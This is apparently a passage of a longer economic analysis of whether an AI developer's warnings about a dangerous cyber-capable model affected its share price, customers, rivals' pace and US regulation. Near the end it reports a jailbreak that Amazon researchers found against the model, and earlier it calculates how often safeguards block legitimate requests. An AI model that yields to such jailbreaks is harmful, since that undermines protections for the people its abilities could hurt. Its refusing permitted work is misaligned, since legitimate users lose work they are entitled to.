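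Averaging over many warnings would make an effect easier to detect, because unrelated price movements tend to cancel out. At the volatility of those four days, a researcher would need about 100 separate warnings to detect an average effect of 2%. But four days are too few to measure volatility well, and newly listed shares often become less volatile. If the standard deviation fell to 3 percentage points, about nine warnings would be enough, as long as each one surprised investors and came on a day with little other news about the company.

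## Do customers buy more or less from a developer that warns?

Sales are a steadier measure than Anthropic's share price, and they come from a more concrete decision. A business buys a model if it expects the work to be worth more than everything the model will cost:

Net benefit = V − p − qL − K − sD

V is the value of the work, p is the price, q is the chance of a serious failure, and L is the loss that failure would cause. K is the cost of meeting the developer's conditions. The last term accounts for the risk of losing access to the model, where s is the chance of losing it and D is the cost of the disruption.

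Suppose, using invented numbers, that a bank expects $10 million of work a year from a model that costs $4 million. It would spend $1 million on meeting the developer's conditions. It also sees a 1% chance of a failure that would cost $200 million and a 10% chance of a cut-off that would cost $5 million. Its expected net benefit is 10 − 4 − 1 − 2 − 0.5 = $2.5 million. After a warning, the bank believes the model is 20% more useful and twice as likely to fail. The first change adds $2 million and the second subtracts $2 million, so the net benefit stays the same. For a design agency that expects the same value from the model but would lose at most $10 million from a failure, the same warning would raise the net benefit by $1.9 million. Warnings should therefore put off the customers with the most to lose, unless those customers want the model for their own defense.

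### Why a warning might attract customers

Customers may take a warning about a model's hacking skill as evidence of quality, but they would learn more by trying the model, and they can easily try a rival's too. Ara Kharazian, lead economist at Ramp, which handles card and invoice payments for American businesses, writes in *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* that OpenAI's coding tool does the same tasks as Anthropic's for less money and that switching between them is very easy. If customers can compare models this easily, a warning should add most to demand before they can use the model, as in April, and much less after a general release.

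Early access gives the chosen customers a head start and gives the developer a chance to sell them more. FIS, which supplies payment technology to banks, was already testing Anthropic's models on its own systems through Project Glasswing. In a testimonial for Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, FIS said a later Anthropic product would expand that work. Anthropic chose the testimonial, so it doesn't show how often early access leads to more business.

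A warning can also create demand for protection, as the analyst Mandeep Singh told Peck. In April the chair of the US Federal Reserve warned the heads of the largest banks about Anthropic's newest model, as Mosk (2026) notes in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*. But banks can buy protection from OpenAI, Microsoft or a security firm. Anthropic gains more than those companies only if banks think its model offers the best defence.

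### What early access did for the Glasswing firms

Mosk, an economist at Queen Mary University of London, studied the firms that had early access to Mythos Preview: the twelve Glasswing launch partners (including Anthropic) and IBM, which joined in May. Mosk counted software flaws in the public list where companies and researchers worldwide record them. Disclosures might have grown without the model, so Mosk compared their growth at the Glasswing firms with that at 267 Chinese firms. Anthropic had barred Chinese-controlled companies from all its models since September 2025, so none of them could have used Mythos Preview.

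| Comparison | Period | Extra disclosures by Glasswing firms |
|---|---|---|
| 267 Chinese firms | October 2025 to September 2026 | 119% |
| The same, leaving out Anthropic | October 2025 to September 2026 | 137% |
| The same, allowing for the Glasswing firms' own trend | January 2024 to September 2026 | 99% |
| The same, with a pretend launch in April 2025 | October 2024 to September 2025 | −3% |
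| 26 large non-Chinese firms | October 2025 to May 2026 | 40% |

The first result amounts to about 36 extra flaws a month for each firm, on top of an earlier average of 29. The extra flaws included serious ones, as disclosures of high-impact flaws rose by about 150%. Flaws found by the firms' own staff rose from about four a month per firm to 32. The median time between registering a flaw and disclosing it fell from 75 days to 22, so the firms were not publishing a backlog. They also repaired the flaws that outsiders reported as quickly as before.

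The 40% in the last row is more useful to a Western customer than the headline result because it is closer to the choice that customer faces. The 26 Western firms in that row could buy models like OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while Chinese firms could not use any leading American model. On one test of building working attacks, Mythos Preview scored 57.2, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 21.4. The comparison with Western firms is less certain, though, and it had to end in May because some of them may have joined Glasswing in June. The lead over Chinese firms was also smaller in the first two months, at about 27% and 68%, so the lead over Western firms might have kept growing.

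Finding flaws is valuable to a company mainly if it prevents attacks, and the evidence that it does is weaker. After the launch, attackers exploited about as many of the Glasswing firms' flaws as before, roughly 6.5 a month across all the firms. The share of flaws exploited fell because the firms were disclosing many more of them. Mosk can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise or fall. Any benefit may also take longer than six months to appear, since attackers had prepared most of that period's attacks before the launch.

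The firms did not obviously save money on independent researchers either. Many software companies pay these researchers for each flaw they report. Experienced researchers who had concentrated on the Glasswing firms' software reported 57% fewer flaws there and moved to other companies' software, but newcomers more than replaced them, and outside reports to the firms roughly tripled.

None of this shows how much the firms would have paid for the model. Anthropic had given them usage credits, so a firm would have used it whether it valued it at $10,000 or $10 million. Their spending after the credits ran out would be better evidence. The study also measures the effect of having the model rather than of announcing it. Disclosures by the Glasswing firms nearly doubled in March, when the firms were already using Mythos Preview but Anthropic had not yet announced it.

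### Why danger might put customers off

Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, expects failures to become more costly as customers let AI act on their real systems. He said in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* that they could slow customers' plans and damage their trust. In the formula above, reports that a developer's own models have misbehaved raise q, while warnings about criminals leave it unchanged.

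Safeguards can block legitimate work. Suppose one request in 1,000 is an attempted attack, and a safeguard stops 99% of attacks but also 2% of legitimate requests. Out of 100,000 requests, it stops 99 attacks and 1,998 legitimate requests, so about 95% of what it stops is legitimate. A design agency might never notice, but a security team's normal work looks like an attack, so it would notice unless it had qualified for a less restricted version.

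Stricter enforcement also has a direct cost. Customers Anthropic had flagged for breaking its usage policies or commercial terms brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). That share of one recent quarter's revenue would be about $0.9 billion to $1.2 billion. Some may have broken commercial terms unrelated to danger, so the cost of safety enforcement alone is probably lower.

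The clearest case of customers objecting to a safety measure is over data retention. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says the company may apply special rules to models that cross certain capability thresholds and would be riskier in the wrong hands. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, it began keeping customers' data for 30 days, including data from businesses to which it had promised by contract to keep none. Anthropic explained that attackers can spread their work over many sessions and accounts, and that nobody can connect the pieces if the company deletes each one immediately.

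Many regulated businesses found this hard to accept, because storing data with another company can mean notifying their own customers and rewriting contracts, and some rules limit who may see legal or medical material. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of AI reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have stored its secret test questions. Anthropic admitted in an August risk report that the policy would be unpopular.

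Anthropic dropped its data retention requirement in September after customers pushed back, Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. OpenAI had already offered to keep no data. Under Anthropic's new system, customers can store the records in their own cloud accounts, and automated alerts go to their own staff. Anthropic designed the system with more than 100 customers and does not charge for it. Eligible customers could use Fable 5 with no data retention until the system was ready.

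The Financial Times story *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users* attributes the data retention rules to the Trump administration, but Anthropic describes them as its own decision. Either way, customers were objecting to a condition of using the model. A bank that cannot let an outsider store its data would have had the same problem even if Anthropic had never called the model dangerous. The warning may have helped a little, since Anthropic says customers generally understood why it wanted the data.

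Customers may also fear losing access. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 after selling it only briefly in June. *Fable 5's Double Exposure* (Willing, 2026) described businesses' new worries about what their AI supplier keeps and whom it lets in, and Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) advised clients on how to discuss the two models with their boards. A company that has built its work around one model may have to rebuild it quickly if that model is withdrawn, so it has good reason to keep a second supplier.

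### What businesses bought after April

Ramp publishes a monthly estimate of the share of American businesses that pay each AI company. The March figures below are its April figures minus the changes it reported for that month.

| Month in 2026 | Paying Anthropic | Paying OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| March | 30.6% | 35.2% |
| April | 34.4% | 32.3% |
| September | 43.7% | 40.6% |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% |

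Anthropic overtook OpenAI in the month it announced Mythos Preview, so businesses clearly did not abandon it. But according to Ramp (2026), its share had already risen by more than six points in March, and it rose by another 3.8 points in April. Nearly all of the March increase must have come before the leak on the 27th. Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* (2026) reported that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon had also won it support from critics of President Trump and briefly sent Claude to the top of the American App Store.

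In October, the two companies' shares added up to 85.4%, but *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) found that only 56.8% of businesses paid for any AI, so at least 28.6% must have paid both companies. That is nearly two thirds of Anthropic's customers. The same calculation for April gives at least 16.1%, or just under half of Anthropic's customers. Businesses may have added a second supplier because they feared losing the first, or because they wanted both products.

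Ramp's index counts the companies that pay, not how much they spend, as The Decoder points out. Spending on Fable 5 is more informative, because it was the first model in Mythos Preview's class that ordinary businesses could buy. Fortune (2026) reported from Ramp's data that, two months after its release, Fable 5 accounted for 11% of companies' spending on Anthropic and its share had stopped growing. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI thesis* called this below expectations. Fable 5 cost $10 per million tokens sent and $50 per million produced, and Anthropic said its Opus 5 model performed nearly as well at half the price. Opus 5 soon overtook Fable 5 in business spending. The April warning did not persuade most customers to pay twice as much for Fable 5 as for Opus 5.

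### Why Anthropic's growth slowed

Anthropic's revenue was $4.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $17 billion in the third. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Some slowing was likely, because growing at 144% again would have required $28 billion of revenue. But revenue also grew by fewer dollars, $5.4 billion compared with $6.8 billion the quarter before.

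Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic's growth just flattened (really)*, argued that revenue hardly grew between July and September. Quarterly totals can hide such a slowdown. Anthropic could have earned $2.5 billion in April, $3.6 billion in May and $5.5 billion in June, which adds up to its actual second-quarter revenue. If it then earned about $5.7 billion in each of the next three months, quarterly revenue would rise by 47% even though monthly revenue had barely changed since June. Rolfes's figures support Blodget's argument, because they imply that Anthropic was earning about $5.4 billion a month in July, close to its monthly average for July to September.

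Part of the slowdown affected the whole industry. Just 1% of the companies in Ramp's data provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive from that group, and SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) reported that spending by the heaviest users peaked in July. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* found that businesses were also paying 41% less per token than in March, and that some had told their staff to use cheaper models by default. Anthropic estimates that it lost about $600 million to price cuts and discounts. Adding that back raises its third-quarter growth only from 47% to 52%.

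OpenAI's growth sped up, so an industry-wide slump cannot be the whole explanation. Its revenue from business customers grew 32% in July alone after it launched new models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*. GPT-5.6, which came out that month, was much cheaper than Fable 5. Mowshowitz also blames Anthropic's slow quarter on Opus models that people disliked, the data retention policy and the appeal of OpenAI's Astra, and mentions claims that demand is weaker in summer.

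Astra apparently took business from Anthropic even though OpenAI had warned about the model in August, which is some evidence against the view that warnings drive customers away. But Astra was released only in early September, so it can explain little of what happened in July and August.

The data retention policy is the explanation most closely connected to danger, but its effect was probably modest. If the policy halved sales of Fable 5, the lost sales would have added another 11% to Anthropic's revenue, or about $1.9 billion, and growth would have been 63%, still far below 144%. Even this overstates the policy's effect, because many of the customers who avoided Fable 5 could buy Opus instead. The government's limits on Fable 5 in June probably explain even less of the slowdown, because they hurt sales mostly at the end of the second quarter, which would have made third-quarter growth look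 better.

The sales figures therefore rule out a large drop in customers after April, but the price cuts and new models would hide a small gain or loss from the warning.

### Experiments on warnings

Controlled experiments avoid this problem by showing a warning to only some people. In *Forbidden Fruit Versus Tainted Fruit* (1996), the psychologists Brad Bushman and Angela Stack tested whether labels warning of violence made people more or less interested in television programmes. The labels increased interest, which fits the theory that people want what others tell them to avoid.

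Yael Steinhart, Ziv Carmon and Yaacov Trope found that a warning's effect on sales depends on how soon buyers expect to receive the product. In one experiment in *Warnings of Adverse Side Effects Can Backfire Over Time* (2013), smokers saw an ad for an unfamiliar cigarette brand, with or without a health warning. The warning reduced purchases among smokers who expected the cigarettes the next day but increased them among those who expected to wait three months. They argue that people think less about specific side effects when a product is far off, while the seller's openness still makes it seem trustworthy.

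A restricted release creates a similar delay, which lasted two months for Mythos Preview. If businesses behaved like the smokers, the warning would have improved their opinion of the model in April and put some of them off in June, when they had to decide whether to use it. Fable 5's slow start fits that pattern, but its price and data rules are simpler explanations.

There are good reasons to doubt that businesses behave this way. Someone choosing a television programme can enjoy breaking a rule, while a company's purchase usually has to satisfy security and compliance staff who will take the blame if it goes wrong. The experiment also did not test whether a warning can attract customers as a sign of quality, because a cancer warning gives smokers no reason to think a cigarette is better.

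Ma and Deng (2026) found in *Understanding the Relationship Between Firms' AI Technology Innovation and Consumer Complaints* that, among large American companies between 2009 and 2021, those that innovated more in AI received more complaints. In two online experiments with 410 and 500 participants, emphasising a company's AI innovation made people feel more threatened and more inclined to complain, especially when the AI was in the product rather than in the company's internal operations. But the companies had not warned of danger, and people who complain may still buy. A closer test would give corporate buyers the same model and test results, show only half of them the developer's warning, and compare what each group would pay.

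## Can a warning speed up a rival?

A warning that attracts customers may also show rivals that they are falling behind. If they speed up, they take some of the developer's profit, the loss R in the first section's formula. Ding, of Renmin University of China, modelled this problem in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, which opens with the example of Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview.

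### Why a rival accelerates only some of the time

In Ding's model, a laboratory privately knows whether it is advanced and whether its tests have produced verifiable evidence that its AI is dangerous. An advanced laboratory has passed a technical milestone, but a rival could still catch up. Advanced laboratories find evidence of danger more often, so a warning suggests progress, although it proves only the danger.

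Only a laboratory with evidence of a dangerous capability can publish a warning, and it may choose to stay silent. Before publishing, it has to check the evidence and remove details that attackers could use, which takes more work for some laboratories than others. When defenders hear a warning, they repair software or tighten access, which makes an accident less likely. A rival that hears the warning either keeps to its schedule or speeds up, for example by starting a training run early.

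The rival has more to gain from accelerating if the laboratory is advanced, but the confirmed danger makes rushing riskier. In Ding's numerical example, a rival that accelerates after a warning gains 10 if the laboratory is advanced and nothing if it is not. Either way it loses 6, half of which comes from the confirmed danger. The rival therefore accelerates only if it thinks the laboratory is at least 60% likely to be advanced. Before it hears anything, it puts the chance at 22%, so it keeps to its schedule.

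If the rival accelerates, an advanced laboratory loses 3 and any other laboratory loses 1, because an advanced laboratory's lead is more valuable. Advanced laboratories therefore stay silent more often than others, even when they have the same evidence of danger.

The rival does not accelerate after every warning because some advanced laboratories stay silent. Suppose that a warning brings the laboratory a return of 4, that the cost of publishing is spread evenly between 0 and 12, and that 70% of laboratories with evidence are advanced. If the rival never accelerated, every laboratory with a cost below 4 would warn. Then 70% of warnings would come from advanced laboratories, and the rival would do better to accelerate. If the rival always accelerated, advanced laboratories would warn only when their cost was below 1, and others when it was below 3. Then only 44% of warnings would come from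 advanced laboratories, and the rival would do better not to accelerate.

In equilibrium, the rival accelerates just often enough that 60% of warnings come from advanced laboratories, which leaves it indifferent. The general formula is:

x = b/B, where B = K₁ + (1 − q)u(K₁ − K₀)/(q − u)

Here x is the chance that the rival accelerates after a warning, and b is the laboratory's return from warning. K₁ is the laboratory's loss from the rival's acceleration if the laboratory is advanced, and K₀ is its loss if it is not. Among laboratories with evidence, q is the share that are advanced, and u is how sure the rival has to be that a laboratory is advanced before it accelerates. If q is no higher than u, the rival never accelerates. Otherwise, it always accelerates when b is above B. In the example, B is 3 + (0.3 × 0.6 × 2)/0.1 = 6.6, so with a return of 4, the chance that the rival accelerates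 is 4/6.6, or 61%.

| | Return of 4 | Return of 7 | Return of 4, with a confidential channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories with evidence that warn publicly | 18% | 33% | 21% |
| Other laboratories with evidence that warn publicly | 28% | 50% | 33% |
| Share of public warnings from advanced laboratories | 60% | 61% | 60% |
| Chance that the rival accelerates after a public warning | 61% | 100% | 8% |
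| Change in the chance of an accident, in percentage points | −0.02 | +0.08 | −0.16 |

### When rewards for warning make accidents likelier

Part of the return, worth 0.75 in the example, is the laboratory's own benefit from preventing an accident, since an accident would hurt the whole industry. The rest comes from outside the laboratory, through the publicity, subsidies and legal protection that Ding mentions. A higher valuation from investors would work the same way.

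In this model, if a laboratory gets no outside reward for warning, a voluntary warning always makes accidents less likely. Publishing costs the laboratory money and may lose it business to the rival, so it warns only if it expects defenders to prevent more harm than the rival's haste will cause. This reasoning fails if the warning mainly protects the laboratory's own customers while the rival's haste endangers other people.

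Outside rewards weaken this restraint, because a laboratory may warn just to get the reward. In the example, defenders who hear a warning cut the chance of an accident by three percentage points, and a rival that accelerates raises it by four. Warnings therefore prevent more accidents than they cause as long as the rival accelerates after fewer than three quarters of them, which holds when the total return is below 4.95. With no outside reward, warnings lower the overall chance of an accident by 0.020 points. An outside reward of about 1.7 nearly doubles that benefit, to 0.039 points, because more laboratories warn. At a total return of 4, the benefit falls to 0.024 points.

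Doubling the return from 2 to 4 makes the rival accelerate four times as often, because it doubles both the number of warnings and the chance that the rival accelerates after each one. Someone who checked only the published warnings would miss this harm, because every warning would still be true and 60% would still come from advanced laboratories. With several rivals whose costs differed, that share would rise a little, but Ding finds that acceleration would still become more common.

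Investors fit the model fairly well because they can't see which laboratories are advanced either, so they reward every warning equally. At a return of 4, they would think a laboratory that warned was 60% likely to be advanced, compared with 20% for one that stayed silent. If they would pay 5 more for a laboratory they knew was advanced, a warning would earn a laboratory about 2. But at any return up to 6.6, an advanced laboratory expects to lose 45% of its return to faster competition from the rival, compared with 15% for any other laboratory, so advanced laboratories keep a smaller share of what investors pay for a warning.

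A confidential channel to defenders reduces the problem. In Ding's example, the channel reaches fewer defenders, so each report lowers the chance of an accident by two points instead of three. An advanced laboratory gives up a return of only 0.25 by using it. If the rival accelerated after more than about 8% of public warnings (0.25/3), every advanced laboratory would switch to the confidential channel. Public warnings would then no longer be evidence of progress, so the rival would have no reason to accelerate. In equilibrium, about a third of the advanced laboratories that report do so confidentially.

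Project Glasswing could not have kept Anthropic's warning from rivals, because its launch partners included Google, which builds competing models. Anthropic also wanted to reach defenders outside the group. Logan Graham told Axios that the company had to speak publicly so that the security industry would know what might be coming soon.

Compulsory publication would have the opposite effect to a confidential channel. If every laboratory had to publish its evidence, 70% of the reports would come from advanced laboratories, and the rival would speed up after every report. In the example, this would raise the chance of an accident by 0.2 points.

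Two of Ding's assumptions fit the Mythos announcement poorly. In Ding's model, a warning proves only that a danger exists, but Anthropic also published test results, so OpenAI could learn about Mythos's abilities directly. Ding also assumes that confirmed danger makes the rival more cautious. In cybersecurity, the dangerous ability is also the product, so a rival may respond mostly to its commercial value. If the rival did not worry about the danger at all, it would accelerate once it was 30% sure that the laboratory was advanced, and it would do so after every warning even at a return of 4.

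### When news of a lead discourages a rival

News that a competitor is ahead can also make a firm try less hard. Kocourek (2021), in *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race*, studied two firms that each need two breakthroughs to win a patent. Each firm chooses how much effort to make, and after its first breakthrough it can prove its success without revealing the technology.

When a firm learns that its rival has made a breakthrough, it reduces its effort if it has made none itself, because it is now less likely to win. If it has already made one, it increases its effort, because the two firms are now level and the next breakthrough decides the race. If both firms can see each other's progress and the research is fairly difficult (0.2 on Kocourek's scale), the equations give a 29% cut in effort for the trailing firm and a 36% increase for the level firm.

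A firm gains from revealing a breakthrough only if its rival is behind and likely to stay there. In Kocourek's model, firms reveal their first breakthrough immediately when research is hard and never when it is easy. Research counts as hard if a firm without competitors, starting from nothing, would expect to make less than about 26% of the patent's value, and as easy if it would expect more than about 35%. In between, firms reveal only some of the time. These cutoffs come from numerical solutions, not a general proof. The model also leaves out that revealing a breakthrough can help a firm raise money and can show rivals that a problem is solvable, both of which matter in AI.

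Ding compares the new model with a 2026 paper by Kocourek and Kováč on when revealing progress discourages a rival. The results differ because Ding assumes that the rival can still catch up with an advanced laboratory, so learning about the lead gives the rival more reason to invest. If the lead were too large to overcome, the same news would discourage investment. Advanced laboratories would then gain the most from warning and would warn more often than others.

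The leading AI developers look nearly level, since GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview within about a month. A small developer with no hope of matching Mythos Preview for years might have given up or looked for another market. A warning could therefore spur on Anthropic's strongest rivals and discourage its weakest. On balance, that would hurt Anthropic, because the strongest rivals can take the most customers.

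### How long defenders keep their head start

A faster rival also leaves defenders less time to act on a warning. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models how long a developer should give defenders early access to a new AI model. In the paper's model, a defender has to find a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take about nine weeks to install. An attacker only has to find the flaw and turn it into a working attack, or work backwards from the patch once it is out. Each side attempts one step a week, and a better AI model makes each attempt more likely to succeed.

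Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 play five kinds of security expert and estimate these chances from published tests. The estimates give an attacker with Mythos Preview a 26% chance each week of turning a known flaw into an attack, compared with 14% using Opus 4.6. A step with a 26% weekly chance takes 1/0.26, or just under four weeks, on average. Adding up the steps for a single flaw gives these average times:

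| Who has Mythos Preview | Attacker has a working attack | Defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defenders only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Nobody | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |

The defender finishes first only if it alone has the new model. When both sides get the model, both speed up, but the attacker has fewer steps to complete and still finishes first. Withholding the model from everybody doesn't help either, because attackers can use the previous one.

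In the full model with two flaws, the best period of early access to Mythos Preview is 24 weeks, which reduces the frequency of attacks by about a fifth compared with a public release. With one flaw, the best period is 12 weeks. These durations depend on the cost of delay, and Landolt and colleagues chose its value themselves because no public data exist. The case for some early access is firmer, because it was the best choice in 95% of simulations that varied the estimated abilities of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. Anthropic released Fable 5 nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, but with safeguards meant to keep attackers from using its full abilities.

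The study leaves competition between developers to future work, but competition may matter more than how long any one developer gives defenders early access. Defenders lose their head start as soon as another company releases an equally capable model without effective safeguards. If a public warning leads a rival to release such a model sooner, it partly defeats the purpose of a restricted release. The developer could give defenders early access without announcing it, but many defenders would then not know they needed to prepare.

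### Did Anthropic's warning speed up OpenAI?

On 14 April, a week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI expanded Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that gives vetted security workers access to less restricted models. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and it offered those in the highest tiers a new model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* describes the expansion as in effect "a direct response" to Project Glasswing. OpenAI's post, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), presents it as a continuation of earlier work and does not mention Mythos.

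The dates mostly support OpenAI. In December 2025 it said it would soon give defenders tiered access to stronger capabilities (*Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, 2025). Its models' scores on capture-the-flag tasks had risen from 27% to 76% in three months, and it was already planning as though each new model might be dangerous. It launched the access programme on 5 February, with $10 million in usage credits for defenders (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). On the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a source told Axios that OpenAI was already finishing a similar model for the same programme. Two days later, Axios corrected a report that OpenAI was restricting its next general model, because the restricted release was a separate cybersecurity product (*Scoop*, 2026).

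Anthropic may still have influenced the details of OpenAI's release, since the March leak gave OpenAI more than two weeks to bring its announcement forward or admit more people. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity (Axios, *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, 2026), which sounds like a criticism of Anthropic's short list of partners. His comment and Altman's remark about "fear-based marketing" suggest that Anthropic affected how OpenAI presented its products, but not that it sped up OpenAI's research.

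Giving more defenders access also differs from the acceleration in Ding's model, which means faster work on new capabilities. GPT-5.5 is a more relevant case. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) puts its release two weeks before 7 May, about 16 days after the Mythos announcement. A source told Axios that the version for defenders was roughly on par with Mythos (*OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders*, 2026). OpenAI can hardly have trained such a model in 16 days, though it could have released a finished one early. Any effect on research would be more likely to show up in later models, such as Astra. Finding it would require comparing OpenAI's release dates and computing use with its plans from before the warning. Ding concludes that public records cannot settle whether Anthropic changed OpenAI's schedule.

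OpenAI has reacted quickly to rumours of progress elsewhere in mathematics, but the episode is poor evidence that a safety warning would lead it to start an expensive and risky training run early. On 1 September, after its researchers heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, it set a new internal AI model to work on the remaining ones. A week later it announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time (Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, 2026). OpenAI already had the AI model and needed only to redirect it, and proving a theorem about fluids carries little danger. In Ding's model, a rival whose costs and risks are that low will accelerate on much weaker news than one that must start an expensive and risky training run.

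Anthropic probably lost more business to OpenAI by withholding Mythos Preview than by warning about it. OpenAI had been selling GPT-5.5 to the public for nearly seven weeks when Anthropic released Fable 5. If Anthropic had issued the same warning and sold the model with safeguards on the same day, OpenAI would have learned just as much about the model but would not have had those weeks without competition from it. Anthropic may not have been able to do this, since it said in April that the safeguards were not ready.

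## Do announcements bring tighter regulation, and can regulation help the developer?

American officials reacted to Mythos Preview even sooner than OpenAI did. On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the model, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell gathered the heads of Wall Street banks at the Treasury. They wanted the banks to defend their systems against Mythos and similar models, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Kevin Hassett, President Trump's national economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on Fox News (Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026)).

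Many of the bankers were already in Washington for another event, so officials could have called the meeting at short notice. But Anthropic was coordinating the release with national security agencies, and Bessent probably knew about the model before the public did. If he did, a private briefing would have led to the same meeting even without a public warning. The meeting put no restriction on Anthropic, and some of the company's most valuable potential customers learned there that its model was powerful.

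Later government actions were less comfortable for developers, and they had different causes.

| Date in 2026 | US government action | Main trigger | Developers affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to March | Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk | Political dispute over military use | Anthropic |
| 7 April | Treasury and Federal Reserve warn bank heads | Announcement, or the briefing behind it | None restricted |
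| 5 May | Commerce Department agrees to test models | Announcement, then similar models from rivals | Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI |
| 2 June | Executive order sets up voluntary testing | The same | All leading developers |
| 12 June | Export control on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Demonstration by another company | Anthropic |
| Late June | Request to limit GPT-5.6 | Officials' own preview of the model | OpenAI |
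| 29 September | White House Accord | No single trigger | Several, including Anthropic and OpenAI |

### From deregulation to voluntary testing

On his first day in office, Trump cancelled an order by President Biden that asked developers to evaluate their models for safety. By early May 2026, his staff were discussing a formal government role in vetting new models (Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026)). Hassett said on 6 May that developers should release such models only once they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", referring to the agency that approves American medicines (Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026)).

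The Decoder's *White House briefed Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI* attributes the change mainly to Mythos, but also to public concern about AI and the departure of David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, who had opposed regulation. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, was already using Mythos, so officials did not have to rely on Anthropic's claims about what it could do. GPT-5.5 had also caught up with Mythos by then. The announcement probably determined when the White House acted, but officials would have faced the same question within weeks because of a second model with similar ability.

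Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) on 2 June. The White House had postponed a nearly identical order in late May, after inviting AI executives to the signing (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The signed order tells agencies to develop a secret test of models' hacking ability, and the head of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

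### The June export control

Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic under a different law. Anthropic had released two versions of one model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about Fable 5 several times beforehand and heard no objection.

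Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic about it, and on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also raised it with White House officials during a call about something else. They urged him to tell Bessent (Herrera and Nolan, 2026, *The week that changed AI*). Jassy told Bessent that he was also worried about other developers' models. Axios found that at least five more companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

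At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring government approval before any foreign national could use either model. Anthropic and the government disagree about what happened before the letter arrived. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw both models, without explaining the threat. Officials said they had already spent hours asking Anthropic to act. According to Fortune (2026), Sacks, who still advised the administration, said that Amodei had refused and that the government imposed the control reluctantly.

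American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The control therefore covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, and the company had no quick way to check its users' nationality. By about 10 p.m. it had withdrawn both models from everyone.

The government did not publish the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says it probably relied on a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for exports that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department often uses this power to stop sales of chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but had never used it so broadly. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". One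 difficulty, which the legal site Lawfare also raised, is that someone who uses a model over the internet never receives the model itself, so it is unclear whether anything has been exported.

Anthropic objected mainly that the jailbreak revealed nothing dangerous. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it described the technique as asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. It said the flaws were minor and already known, and that GPT-5.5 could find them without a jailbreak. It added that if the government withdrew every model with a narrow jailbreak, no leading developer could release anything.

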